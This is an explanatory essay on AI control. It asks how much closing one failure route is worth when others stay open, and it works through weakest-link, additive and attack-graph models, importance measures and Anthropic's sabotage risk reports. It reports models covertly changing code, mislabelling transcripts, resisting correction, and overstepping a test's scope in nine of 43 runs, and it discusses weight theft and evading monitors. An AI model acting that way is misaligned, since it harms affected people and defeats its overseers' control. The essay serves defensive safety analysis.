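# How much is one fix worth when an AI system has other routes to failure?

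## What does it mean to close one route and leave others open?

AI control is a set of measures for keeping an AI system from doing serious harm even if the system is trying to. A company that lets a language model write and run code might confine the model to a sealed-off computing environment, have a second model review its actions, and require a person to approve changes to important software. All of these measures have gaps. When the company closes one gap, others usually stay open, so the fix might make the system much safer or hardly safer at all, depending on which gaps remain.

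### Control, and why the adversary may be the model

Engineers have long used the word "control" for regulating a running system so that it does what they want despite disturbances. A thermostat does this with a feedback loop, measuring a room's temperature and switching the heating on or off. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, starts from this ordinary sense and then considers a harder case, in which a highly capable AI system may attempt to undermine its control mechanisms. It also warns that models can now often detect when they are being tested, so a safeguard that works in testing may not work afterwards.

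Control differs from alignment, which means making a model robustly pursue the objectives its developers intend. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, describe alignment as sufficient for control but not necessary, because strong enough safety measures might contain even an unaligned system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists training methods and the filtering of training data under developing safer models, and lists content filters, monitors and sandboxes (environments that stop an AI agent from acting directly on the world) under monitoring and control.

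Most computer security assumes an adversary outside the system. In AI control, the adversary may be the model itself, which is already inside the defences and has the permissions its work requires. Here, "trying" to cause harm describes behaviour, meaning that the model selects actions that lead toward the harm and around the safeguards. In theory, an agent with almost any goal has some reason to acquire resources, stay in operation and avoid interference, so an agent with the wrong goal may resist correction even if nobody designed it to.

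The evidence is patchier than the theory. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 empirical studies of properties such as strategic deception and self-preservation, and judged loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a rating of the evidence rather than a probability. They mainly criticised the experiments for using artificial settings, and their assessment only covers systems up to mid-2025. In further simulations, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues observed frontier models covertly changing code and mislabelling transcripts in ways that would affect later outcomes.

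In a 2026 test, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, asked Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. Overstepping a task's bounds is weaker evidence of misalignment than a hidden plan against the model's developers would be, but a control measure has to stop both. The cybersecurity commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" that August.

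There is a case for control even if models don't scheme all the time. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, the Anthropic researcher Bowman (2025) doubted that the models of that year had latent malign intentions, but he could not rule out rare failures in which something in the context makes a model behave abnormally. One such conversation among a great many could be enough to cause harm if the model had the necessary permissions at the time.

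### The safety case

To show that their safeguards together make a system safe, developers can write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts: scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. The scope sets the conditions under which the argument holds, such as who can use the system and which safeguards are running. The objectives define "safe enough". In one of the paper's illustrations, the risk is unacceptable if the system has at least a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. The arguments connect the evidence, such as test results and expert consultations, to the objectives. Reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise.

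The UK nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that AI developers have adopted the term but not much of the method. Aerospace systems are safe to deploy because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, whereas AI developers tend to write their arguments after the model exists and base them on tests that found nothing wrong. A badly done safety case becomes "paper safety", a rubber stamp. Bowman called Anthropic's first attempt a "risk report" for a related reason: in other fields, a safety case implies rigorous methods and decades of failure statistics, and AI safety has not reached that level.

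*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was originally going to make three largely independent arguments, as Bowman recalled: that the model is not capable of catastrophic sabotage, that it does not intend any, and that if it tried, people would notice and step in before anything too bad happened. The last of these, the control argument, was not convincing on its own because neither Anthropic nor any other leading laboratory had all the infrastructure it would need. The capability argument was weaker still, since models without monitoring could already do "a lot of quite scary things". So the team listed nine representative ways sabotage could lead to catastrophe and argued through them one at a time. Anthropic's February 2026 report lists eight.

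### Routes and layers

Each item on such a list is a route, meaning one way a protected system can fail seriously. Security writers call this an "attack vector", and Anthropic calls it a "pathway". Bowman's examples include tampering with the results of safety experiments, a model stealing its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and sabotaging decisions in government. Each route is defined by the critical action the model would have to take first, and the catastrophe itself usually comes later.

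A layer is one of several safeguards that an attempt must pass in turn on the same route. Defence in depth means using several layers, so that the failure of one does not by itself cause harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares this to controlling infectious disease, where vaccines, masks and hand-washing each fail some of the time but together cut infections substantially. For AI, the layers might be a safety-trained model, input filters, output filters and content monitors.

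Routes and layers combine in opposite ways:

```
SERIOUS FAILURE happens if any one of these succeeds:

   Route A   succeeds only if   layer A1 fails AND layer A2 fails
      OR
   Route B   succeeds only if   layer B1 fails AND layer B2 fails
      OR
   Route C   succeeds only if   layer C1 fails AND layer C2 fails
```

An adversary needs only one route to work, but every layer of defense on that route has to fail. Security engineers draw this structure as an "attack tree", with "or" joining alternative branches and "and" joining steps that must all happen. Adding a third layer to route A makes A harder but does nothing about B.

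In real systems, one safeguard can protect against several routes to failure, which a diagram with separate branches would hide. While preparing the pilot report, Anthropic's staff found a file-permissions issue that nobody had been tracking and that mattered to two or three of the nine pathways. Repairing a shared safeguard reduces the risk on several routes at once, and its failure raises the risk on all of them.

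The list of routes may also be incomplete, and any missing routes still count toward the total risk. Developers look for them with red teams, which are people or AI systems whose job is to defeat the safeguards. But a red team that finds nothing has not shown that the risk is low. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that red teams often miss bugs, particularly when they have limited access or resources.

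### What a fix is worth

A fix is a change that closes a route or makes it less likely to succeed. Putting a value on it requires a measure of risk. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, follow a safety standard in which risk combines the probability and the severity of harm, and they count as mitigation any measure that lowers either. If all serious failures are about equally bad, severity drops out, and risk is simply the probability of a serious failure. The marginal value of a fix is then

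**marginal value = total risk before the fix − total risk after the fix**

with everything else unchanged. If the risk falls from 8% to 5%, the fix was worth three percentage points.

Both terms on the right are *total* risk, so they include the risk from the other routes. Suppose a building has two unlocked doors, and a burglar will certainly come tonight and try both if necessary. Locking the front door leaves the chance of a burglary at 100%, so the marginal value of that lock is zero. Locking the back door afterwards reduces the chance to zero, so an identical lock is now worth 100 percentage points. If the owner had locked the back door first, the values would be swapped. If the intruder is instead a stray dog that goes to one door at random and leaves if that door is shut, the first lock halves the chance that it gets in, and the second removes the other half.

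The value of a fix depends on which other routes are open and how an adversary chooses among them. This makes the phrase "everything else unchanged" ambiguous. The other safeguards stay the same, but whether the adversary changes routes depends on the adversary, so no definition can settle it.

The value of a fix also depends on the other defenses along the same route. Improving the monitor behind a sandbox adds nothing if the sandbox never leaks, but it starts to be worthwhile if the sandbox leaks one time in five.

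### Closing, hardening and noticing

Developers who say they have "fixed" a route may mean different things. Closing a route means that attempts to use it can no longer succeed. Removing a permission closes any route that can't work without it, but often makes the system less useful, because the system may need the same permission for its intended tasks. A sandbox, for example, limits harm by keeping an agent from acting on the world, which also keeps it from finishing some of its tasks.

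Hardening a route makes failure through it less likely but still possible. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates content filters as very effective against accidental harm and misuse, but still vulnerable to some attacks.

A developer can also make an attempt easier to notice, but this helps only if somebody responds. Bowman says that most of the last several months of work on the pilot report went into gathering information about who would see the model do something strange, whom they would tell, and how quickly anyone would react. Noticing an attempt is little use if it has already done irreversible damage. Anthropic (2025) found its evidence strongly reassuring about routes that require long, reliable execution without detection, but less so about routes that a single action could complete. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers asynchronous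 monitoring separately from blocking measures such as sandboxing and reviews of code changes, and gives separate arguments for reversible and irreversible harms.

Noticing an attempt has one advantage over closing a route. Developers learn something about the model from an attempt they catch, and they can then restrict the model on every route at once, including routes they had not thought of.

### Three open routes

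Suppose, for illustration, that a system has three open routes, and that an attempt succeeds with probability 10% on route A, 5% on route B, and 2% on route C. Each number is the chance that the model gets past every layer on a route if it tries that route. The 10% for route A could come from one layer that fails half the time and another that fails one time in five, since 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 if the failures are independent.

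The figures don't show how often the model makes an attempt, whether it gets one attempt or many, whether it can tell which route is easiest, or whether a failed attempt exposes it. Suppose also that the developers have time to close only route A. How much risk that removes depends on how they fill in these missing details, and there are three standard ways to do so.

In the weakest-link model, total risk equals the risk of the easiest open route, as with the burglar. In the additive model, each open route adds to the total risk, as each door does with the dog. In the correlated-failure model, several safeguards tend to fail in the same situations, so a fix's value depends on whether it addresses the weakness they share.

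## What is a fix worth if the attacker takes the easiest route left?

In the weakest-link model, the attacker (which may be the AI system itself) knows how likely each route is to work, makes one attempt, and picks the route with the best chance. If n routes are open and succeed with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, then

**total risk = max(p₁, p₂, …, pₙ)**

where "max" stands for the largest number in the list. With routes of 10%, 5% and 2%, total risk is 10%. If the developers close route A, the attacker turns to route B and succeeds 5% of the time, so the fix is worth five percentage points. That is the gap between A and the next-easiest route, and only half of what A's own 10% might suggest. Closing B alone is worth nothing, because the attacker was going to use A anyway, and the same is true of C.

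Hardening A enough to bring it down from 10% to 5% also gains all five points, but further work on A gains nothing until somebody improves B too.

These zeros depend on the developers' estimates being right. Suppose there is a 30% chance that B's risk is really 12%, and that the attacker would know it. Closing B then has a 30% chance of lowering the overall risk from 12% to 10%, which is worth 0.6 percentage points on average. Closing A is worth 3.5 points instead of five, because the attacker would use B anyway if its risk is 12%.

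### Why fixes need to be valued in bundles

Now suppose that B is definitely as easy as A:

| Routes closed | Risk with routes of 10%, 5%, 2% | Risk with routes of 10%, 10%, 2% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| A only | 5% (gain of 5 points) | 10% (no gain) |
| B only | 10% (no gain) | 10% (no gain) |
| C only | 10% (no gain) | 10% (no gain) |
| A and B | 2% (gain of 8 points) | 2% (gain of 8 points) |

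When routes A and B are tied at 10%, no single fix has any value because at least one of them stays open, but closing both is worth eight percentage points.

A security team that values each possible fix by itself, makes the best one and repeats can miss a better combination. In the tied system, the team finds nothing worth doing and stops, because closing A or B alone doesn't lower the risk. The method can also fail when one fix does look worthwhile. Suppose the team can make two changes, and one option is a better monitor that makes every route a tenth less likely to succeed. The monitor alone lowers the risk from 10% to 9%, so the team chooses it over closing A or B. The routes are now at 9%, 9% and 1.8%, and closing just one of the tied routes still doesn't help. The team ends up at 9%, when closing both A and B would have lowered the risk to 2%.

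The remedy is to value fixes in combination, by calculating the total risk that remains after each affordable set and choosing the set that leaves the least. This gets laborious, since twenty candidate fixes make just over a million sets. If every fix closes exactly one route and all fixes cost the same, a shortcut is to close the attacker's easiest route first and work down the list. The shortcut is unreliable when costs differ or a single fix affects several routes.

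Fielder, Panaousis and colleagues (2015), in *Comparing Decision Support Approaches for Cyber Security Investment*, also assume that a security budget protects an organisation only as well as it protects the weakest target. They favour working out how best to use each safeguard by itself, then choosing a combination with a "knapsack" algorithm, which searches for the most valuable set of items that fits within a limit.

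### Where the rule came from

The weakest-link rule comes from the economics of public goods, which benefit everyone in a group whether or not they helped to provide them. Under this rule, the amount of the good that a community gets equals the smallest contribution made by any member. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, wrote this as X = min xᵢ, where X is the amount of the good and xᵢ is the contribution of member i.

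Hirshleifer also gave a formula for cases between this rule and a plain sum. It ranks contributions from smallest to largest and gives each rank its own weight. A similar formula works for routes. An attacker might take the easiest route 80% of the time, the second easiest 15% and the third 5%, perhaps because it sometimes misjudges them. With routes of 10%, 5% and 2%, the risk is then 8.85%, and closing B is worth 0.55 points instead of zero. The zeros in the table are therefore an extreme case, but the true values are close to zero if the attacker is usually right about which route is easiest.

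About two decades later, Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applied the idea to computer systems whose reliability depends on the efforts of several programmers and administrators. One example is a city wall of uneven height, where the chance of a successful defence depends on the lowest point. Nobody gains by building their own stretch higher than the lowest one, so the person who benefits least from the wall per unit of effort sets its height. If some people find the work harder than others, larger groups also build worse walls, because they are more likely to include somebody who finds it very hard.

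Both economists were describing several defenders who share one good, and their main worry was that people would leave the work to each other. A single developer with several open routes differs because it pays for all the defenses and can choose to strengthen any of them. Its system is still only as secure as its easiest route, and a longer list of routes is still more likely to include an easy one. Varian's worry about incentives may also apply inside a large company if separate teams own separate routes.

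### Attack costs, uncertainty and repeated rounds

A developer rarely knows which route is easiest, and can usually make more changes later. In *The Iterated Weakest Link* (2010), Böhme and Moore include both facts in a model they first presented in 2009.

A defender protects an asset against several threats and can buy a matching defence for each. Each threat costs the attacker money to carry out. The attacker knows these costs exactly and carries out the cheapest unblocked threat, but only if doing so is profitable. The defender knows what the defences cost but can only estimate what each threat would cost the attacker. The true costs scatter around these estimates with standard deviation σ. In the repeated version, the defender sees which threat the attacker used and can block it before the next round.

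In the worked example, the asset is worth $1 million and earns 5%, and a successful attack costs the defender $25,000. The cheapest of the 25 threats costs the attacker $15,000, the next $16,000, and so on up to $39,000.

Suppose first that the defender knows these costs exactly and that the attacker gains what the defender loses. The first ten threats each cost less than $25,000, so they are profitable. The eleventh breaks even. Böhme and Moore's best number of defences is 11, which implies that the defender has to block the break-even threat too. The cheapest threat left then costs $26,000, and the attacker stays away.

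A defender who stops at ten defences still loses $25,000 a round, the same as with none, and has also paid for the ten. If the defender adds them in order, each of the first ten has a marginal value of zero and the eleventh is worth $25,000 a round. The full set still pays for itself. Böhme and Moore put its return at 51.5%, which means that all 11 defences together cost about $16,500 a round.

The best strategy changes once the defender is unsure of the attacker's costs:

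| Uncertainty about attack costs (σ) | 0 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chance to invest: best number of defences | 11 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| One chance to invest: rounds with an attack | 0% | 2.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Repeated rounds: best number of defences at the start | 11 | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Repeated rounds: rounds with an attack | 0% | 6.1% | 15.7% | 32.7% |

At σ = 1, the estimates are typically off by about $1,000, and a defender with only one chance to invest buys a twelfth defence as a margin of safety. The cheapest threat then left has an expected cost of $27,000, with roughly a 2% chance that its true cost is low enough to attract the attacker. At σ = 4, almost any threat might turn out to be cheap. Blocking enough of them to keep the attacker out would cost more than the attacks do, so the defender buys nothing and accepts an attack in every round.

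With repeated rounds, the defender can start with fewer defences and learn from the attacks which threats are cheap to exploit. At σ = 1, this raises attacks from 2.4% to 6.1% of rounds, but it also raises the return on security spending from 31.2% to 52.8%, because less money goes on threats nobody would have used. At σ = 4, the defender begins with seven defences, where a defender with a single chance would have given up. Böhme and Moore conclude that spending too little on security at first can be rational, and that some successful attacks are a side effect of a sensible strategy. They add that when defences need a large initial outlay, a moderately uncertain defender should buy more of them in advance.

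### When waiting is rational

Waiting is the better choice in this example for four reasons. The defender is unsure which threat is cheapest, so buying every defence in advance would waste money. It gets further rounds and can still buy the missing defence later. It notices successful attacks and can tell which threat the attacker used. Finally, a successful attack costs $25,000, which is not catastrophic because it is only 2.5% of the asset's value and half of the $50,000 that the asset earns.

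AI developers meet the first condition easily. They often meet the second, since they can add safeguards between one model and the next or while a model is in use. The third is doubtful, because a model that successfully sabotages something may leave no sign of it, and then the developers learn nothing from the round they lost.

The fourth condition is the most serious problem. At σ = 1, the patient defender suffers an attack in 6.1% of rounds and loses $25,000 each time, an average of about $1,500 a round. If each attack destroyed the whole asset and the frequency stayed the same, the average loss would be $61,000 a round, more than the asset earns. The defender would also have no later rounds in which to use what it had learned.

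Some failures of AI control are like the $25,000 loss. If a model slips a bad change into a company's code and a reviewer finds it a week later, the company can reverse the change and close the route. Nobody can reverse a model's copying of its own weights to an outside server, and sabotage that leads to deaths is worse. Anthropic's practice of arguing separately about reversible and irreversible harms fits this division well. Böhme and Moore's case for waiting is reasonable for reversible harms, provided that somebody is watching. It fails for irreversible harms, which put developers back in the version with one chance to invest. They can't accept that version's conclusion that they should buy nothing when uncertainty is high, either, because it also assumes that attacks do little enough damage to tolerate.

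Böhme and Moore also count only the defender's own losses, and say public policy may need to correct for the harm that weak security does to others. That harm matters more for AI than for most security problems, because much of the damage from a catastrophe would fall on people outside the company that chose to wait.

Red teams can partly solve this problem by searching for the easiest route as an attacker would and reporting it before anyone uses it. The developers then learn about the route without suffering an attack, and they can close it and ask the red team to try again. How well this works depends on how closely the red team's idea of "easiest" matches the attacker's.

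### Routes that share steps

In a real network, an attacker usually reaches the target through a series of steps, and different routes share some of them. Security researchers map this with an attack graph, in which each point is a level of access and each arrow is a step that could take the attacker from one level to another. Every arrow has a probability of success. The probability of a whole path is the product of the probabilities along it, and under the weakest-link rule

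**total risk = the probability of the most likely path to the target**

*Optimal Security Hardening over a Probabilistic Attack Graph* (Buczkowski, Hankin and Malacaria, 2022) illustrates this with a small graph and four safeguards. The attacker can reach the target in one direct step or go through intermediate points, and without safeguards every attempt succeeds. The defender has the budget for two safeguards. Only the third works on the direct step, and it cuts that step's success rate to 10%. The third and fourth together still leave the attacker certain to succeed, because one of the indirect paths avoids both. The second and third together cut the risk to 20%, the best any pair can do, even though no safeguard reduces the risk by itself, because each leaves some path unprotected.

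Buczkowski and colleagues then applied their software to the industrial control system of a medium-sized utility. With no safeguards, the most likely attack succeeded 27% of the time. A bundle of five cheap safeguards cut this to 5%, and a bundle with about four times the direct cost cut it to 2.5%. Replacing the cheap bundle's restrictions on USB drives with monthly software updates left the risk almost unchanged, because both deal with malware that arrives on USB drives. One safeguard can often replace another against the same threat, but if they protect different routes, each may be worth nothing without the other.

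The percentages deserve little trust. The team set each step's chance of success by counting known cases of hacking groups using the technique and dividing by ten. They graded the safeguards by judgement on a four-point scale.

If every path to the target passes through one step, that step is the obvious place to spend. Abdallah, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2020) prove a general version of this in *Behavioral and Game-Theoretic Security Investments in Interdependent Systems Modeled by Attack Graphs*. Their result uses the minimum cut, which is the smallest set of steps whose removal would cut every path. Suppose this set contains N steps, all paths are equally easy to begin with, and spending x on a step multiplies the attacker's chance of succeeding at it by e⁻ˣ. The best use of a budget B is then to divide it equally among the N steps, which leaves a risk of e^(−B/N).

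The proof starts from a standard theorem that a graph whose minimum cut has N steps contains N paths with no step in common. However the defender divides the budget B, at least one of those paths gets B/N or less, and the attacker will find it. Putting B/N on each step of the cut gives every path at least that much, so no other plan does better. With a budget of three units and one step that all paths share, the risk falls to about 5%. If there are instead three routes that share no steps, the same budget lowers the risk only to about 37%.

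Anthropic's file-permissions problem, which affected several pathways at once, looks like a shared step of this kind. Repairing it was surely sensible, but under a strict weakest-link rule, even that fix would be worth nothing if a pathway it didn't cover was just as easy.

Cutting every path may also be impossible. *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (2026), a thesis on Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions, points out that organisations need some steps on these paths for ordinary work, and that the required cuts may exceed the budget.

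### How well people spend a defence budget

People mostly get this problem wrong in the laboratory. In *Network defense and behavioral biases*, Woods, Abdallah and colleagues (2021) gave 91 students 24 units of defence to place on an attack graph and paid them for stopping the attack. Once the units were placed, a computer attacked along the path they left weakest. In one network, two paths to the target shared a single step. The best plan was to put all 24 units on that step, which would stop the attack 73% of the time. Spreading them evenly over all five steps would stop it about 55% of the time.

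Around 26% of the students put everything on the shared step. About 40% put so little there that even a strong tendency to misjudge probabilities could not explain their choice. In another network, one step was useless to defend because strengthening it did not protect the other paths. Still, 46% of the students spent more than one unit on it on average.

Woods and colleagues trace these mistakes to several habits. Many people overestimate small probabilities, so a little protection in many places looks better than it is. Some divide a budget evenly among the options they see. Some prefer to stop an attack early and others late, although a step's position on the path made no difference to the result.

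*MORSHED* (Abdallah, Khalil and colleagues, 2020) reports similar results from 145 students. 27% spent optimally in a network with a shared step, and 29% did in a network with a useless step. Practice helped only slightly, as the average student moved about one unit out of 24 to the shared step over ten rounds.

Students aren't security engineers, but the same paper cites a review of 13 studies comparing students with professionals. Nine found no difference in behaviour, and only one found that the professionals kept closer to theory. The experiments also made the problem much easier than in practice, because the students could see the whole graph and knew exactly how much each unit would help. A safety team that spreads its effort over every route on its list may feel thorough while leaving the easiest one nearly as open as before.

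### Do attackers have to be perfect too?

The security engineer Gaynor argues in *The worst truism in information security* that the common saying that attackers need only one vulnerability while defenders need to be perfect is false and harmful. Every large system has vulnerabilities, so by this standard no system is secure and there is little point in trying. In Gaynor's view, defenders win when finding a vulnerability and exploiting it unnoticed costs more than the assets are worth. When defenders monitor a system, the attacker has to be perfect, because one mistake can alert the defenders and end the attack.

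The economic models support part of this. In Böhme and Moore's model, the attacker gives up when the cheapest remaining threat is unprofitable, even though 14 of the 25 threats are still open. Varian models an attacker and a defender who each choose how much effort to make. If effort costs the defender little enough relative to the value of what it protects, the attacker gives up, and the defender needs only enough effort to keep deterring the attacker.

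Gaynor's objection is a good argument against the saying, but it doesn't refute the weakest-link formula. The 10% for route A is already the chance of getting past every layer, including any monitor whose alarm would bring a response in time. In the formula, the easiest route sets the risk, and that risk can be far from certain, as it is at 10%. Better monitoring lowers the attacker's chances on the routes it covers, but the attacker still picks the route with the highest chance of success.

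An attacker's chance of going unnoticed depends on how many steps the route takes. Suppose each step has a 10% chance of being noticed, independently of the others, and being noticed once is enough to stop the attempt. An attempt that needs 30 steps goes unnoticed about 4% of the time, one that needs ten steps about 35% of the time, and one that needs a single step 90% of the time. So the attacker needs to be close to perfect at each step only when the route is long. This fits Anthropic's finding that its evidence was more reassuring about long routes than about single actions.

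A failed attempt must also have consequences for the attacker. The attack-graph model with the minimum cut assumes that the attacker is detected and removed after a failed step. Without consequences, the attacker can keep trying, and the chance that some attempt succeeds rises with each one. Gaynor warns that defenders who overrate their ability to detect attacks may conclude, after careful analysis, that a system is secure when its attackers would disagree. This warning also applies to safety cases.

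A monitor that covers every route can also be worth more than closing one of them. In the tied system, attacks on the three routes succeed 10%, 10% and 2% of the time. A monitor that stops half of the otherwise successful attempts on every route cuts these rates to 5%, 5% and 1%, which lowers the risk by five percentage points. Closing only one of the tied routes, or monitoring only that route, leaves the risk at 10% because the attacker uses the other.

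## What is a fix worth if the risks of the routes add up?

In the weakest-link model, the attacker gets one attempt. Suppose instead that it can fail on one route at no cost and go on to the next, so that it ends up trying them all. The system then stays safe only if every route holds. If the routes are independent, meaning that the outcome on one has no bearing on the others, the chance that they all hold is the product of the separate chances. So

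**total risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)**

If three routes have risks of 10%, 5% and 2%, the probability that none of them leads to failure is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.838, so the total risk is 16.2%. Adding the three risks gives 17%, which is higher because it overcounts the cases where more than one route would have led to failure.

Engineers draw this as a fault tree, which is like an attack tree but traces an accident back to the failures that could cause it. According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), the plain sum never understates the risk at an "or" junction, or "OR gate", and it is accurate for independent events with probabilities below about 10%. The sum is exact if no two events can happen together, as with the stray dog that only ever goes to one door. If routes share a component, the product formula overstates the risk, as Lundteigen and Rausand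 explain in *Fault Tree Analysis (FTA)*.

Closing a route only helps in the cases where that route would have worked and all the others would have held. Its marginal value is therefore its own risk multiplied by the chance that every other route holds:

| Route closed | Total risk left | Value if the others are open | Value if the others are already closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (10%) | 6.9% | 9.3 points | 10 points |
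| B (5%) | 11.8% | 4.4 points | 5 points |
| C (2%) | 14.5% | 1.7 points | 2 points |

When the risks add up, every fix is worth something, including the two that are worth nothing in the weakest-link model. Each fix is also worth slightly more once the others are in place, because the attacker would less often have succeeded by another route anyway.

This makes planning much easier. The logarithm of the chance that no route leads to failure is exactly the sum of the logarithms of the chances of avoiding failure by each route, so each fix adds a fixed amount to it no matter what else the developers do. A team can value its fixes one at a time and use the knapsack method of Fielder and colleagues to find the best set within its budget, provided that each fix affects only one route.

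Risks roughly add up only when they are small. If two routes each work 90% of the time, the total risk is 99%, and closing one lowers it by nine points, to 90%. For the burglar with two unlocked doors, each route works 100% of the time, so the product formula gives the first lock a value of zero, as the weakest-link rule does.

The additive model also depends on what the 10% for route A means. If it is the chance that the route has a flaw the attacker can use, an attempt that fails once will keep failing, and the attacker has to try another route. But if it is the chance that each attempt succeeds, the attacker can keep trying A and never needs B or C. Closing B and C is then worth nothing, even though the attacker gets many attempts.

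### Importance measures

Nuclear engineers have to decide which of a plant's many pumps, valves and procedures deserve attention. They use "importance measures", which compare the total risk with what it would be if one component were perfect or certain to fail. The same calculations work for routes:

| Measure | How to calculate it | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birnbaum importance | Risk if the route is certain to work, minus risk if it is closed | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
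| Risk reduction worth | Present risk divided by risk if the route is closed | 2.35 | 1.37 | 1.12 |
| Fussell–Vesely importance | Share of present risk that closing the route removes | 57% | 27% | 11% |

Birnbaum importance is the rate at which total risk changes when the risk of one route changes. Haugen and Rausand date it to 1969 in *Importance of Basic Events*. Cutting A from 10% to 9% lowers the total by 0.93 points, and cutting C from 2% to 1% lowers it by 0.86. A one-point cut is therefore worth nearly the same on any route, whereas in the weakest-link model it is worth a full point on A and nothing on C. A route's Birnbaum importance does not depend on its own risk, which Haugen and Rausand say some may regard as a weakness. Multiplying the importance by that risk gives the "improvement potential", which is the marginal value of closing the route.

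Risk reduction worth is the measure for choosing what to improve. Closing A divides the total risk by 2.35, while closing C divides it by only 1.12. Risk reduction worth can also be a difference instead of a ratio, according to the glossary of the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, and that difference is again the marginal value.

Fussell–Vesely (FV) importance shows where the present risk comes from. The table uses the NRC's version, which carries the same information as risk reduction worth (RRW). *Analyzing system changes with importance measure pairs* (Laitonen and Niemelä, 2014) gives the conversion as RRW = 1/(1 − FV). Haugen and Rausand define FV slightly differently, as the chance that a failure path containing the component has occurred, given that the accident has. By that definition, the three routes score 62%, 31% and 12%, which add up to more than 100% because more than one route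 can work at once.

A component can be important to maintain without being the best one to improve. Vesely, Davis and colleagues (1983), in *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications*, paired risk reduction worth with "risk achievement worth", which measures how much the risk would rise if a feature failed. This doesn't help compare the three routes, because total risk goes to 100% if any one of them is certain to lead to failure. It is more useful for comparing layers within a route. Suppose again that route A has two layers, the first failing half the time and the second one time in five. Making either layer perfect closes the route, so they have the same risk reduction worth. But the second layer is more important to maintain, because losing it would raise total risk from 16.2% to 53.5%, while losing the first would raise it to only 25.5%.

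NASA reports that in many past fault trees, fewer than 20% of the basic events contributed more than 90% of the risk. The events' scores often differed by factors of ten or more, so their ranking was generally reliable even when the input data were rough. If AI systems are similar, developers could find the main routes to failure without precise probabilities. But the finding comes from engineered systems whose parts have failure records, and it may not apply to a model that picks its own route.

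Ranking items one at a time can also hide items that matter as a group, according to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), a letter to the NRC's chairman. Suppose the AI system has twenty more routes of 0.5% each, which brings total risk to 24.2%. Closing any one of the twenty lowers total risk by only about 0.4 percentage points, so a team might reasonably drop them all from its list. Closing all twenty lowers it by 8.0 points, almost as much as the 8.4 from closing A.

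The committee's second warning is that an incomplete risk model distorts the scores. If the developers have missed a fourth route of 10%, the risk reduction worth of closing A is really 1.52 instead of 2.35. The value in percentage points changes less, to 8.4 instead of 9.3. In the weakest-link model, the missed route would reduce the value of closing A from five points to zero. If the risks add up, developers with an incomplete list will underestimate the total risk, but can still be roughly right about how many percentage points a fix is worth.

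AI developers seldom have numbers to put into these formulas. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) maps the steps from hazard to harm for six kinds of catastrophe and notes that AI risk modelling puts less emphasis on quantification. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) calls for developers to adapt fault trees and similar tools to AI. It also says that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook how the probabilities of different events depend on each other. The product formula has the same fault if it is used without checking for independence.

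### When a failed attempt can end the attack

The two models differ in what happens after a failure. In the additive model the attacker carries on, and in the weakest-link model it is finished. Most real cases are somewhere in between. Let c be the chance that a failed attempt ends the attacker's chances, for example because the developers notice it and take the model out of use. If the attacker tries the easiest route first and then works down the list, three routes give

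**total risk = p₁ + (1 − p₁)(1 − c)p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − c)²p₃**

The first term is the chance of succeeding on the first attempt. The second route matters only if the first attempt fails and the attacker survives the failure. The third matters only if the attacker survives two failures. Setting c to 0 gives the additive model, and setting it to 1 gives the weakest-link model.

| | c = 0 | c = 0.5 | c = 1 |
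|---|---|---|---|
| Total risk with all routes open | 16.2% | 12.7% | 10.0% |
| Value of closing A | 9.3 points | 6.7 points | 5.0 points |
| Value of closing B | 4.4 points | 1.8 points | 0 |
| Value of closing C | 1.7 points | 0.4 points | 0 |

The attacker does best by starting with the easiest route whenever c is above zero. With two routes, starting with the easier one raises the chance of success by c(p₁ − p₂), or 2.5 percentage points for A and B at c = 0.5. When c is zero, the order makes no difference.

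Better detection lowers the value of closing B and C because it makes the attacker less likely to get to try them. When c goes from 0 to 0.5, the second term of the formula halves and the third falls to a quarter. All the fixes lose value, but closing A keeps about 72% of its value, compared with 40% for B and 25% for C. This is because even a perfect response to failed attempts can't stop the first attempt from succeeding. A developer that reliably catches failures should therefore put most of its remaining effort into the easiest route, while one that rarely catches them has good reason to work through the whole list.

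Better detection lowers total risk even without closing any route. Raising c from 0 to 0.5 lowers it by 3.5 points, slightly less than closing B would. The benefit can't exceed 6.2 points, because the risk never falls below the 10% on A. This benefit doesn't include that of a monitor that interrupts an attempt before it does harm, which is already part of each route's probability.

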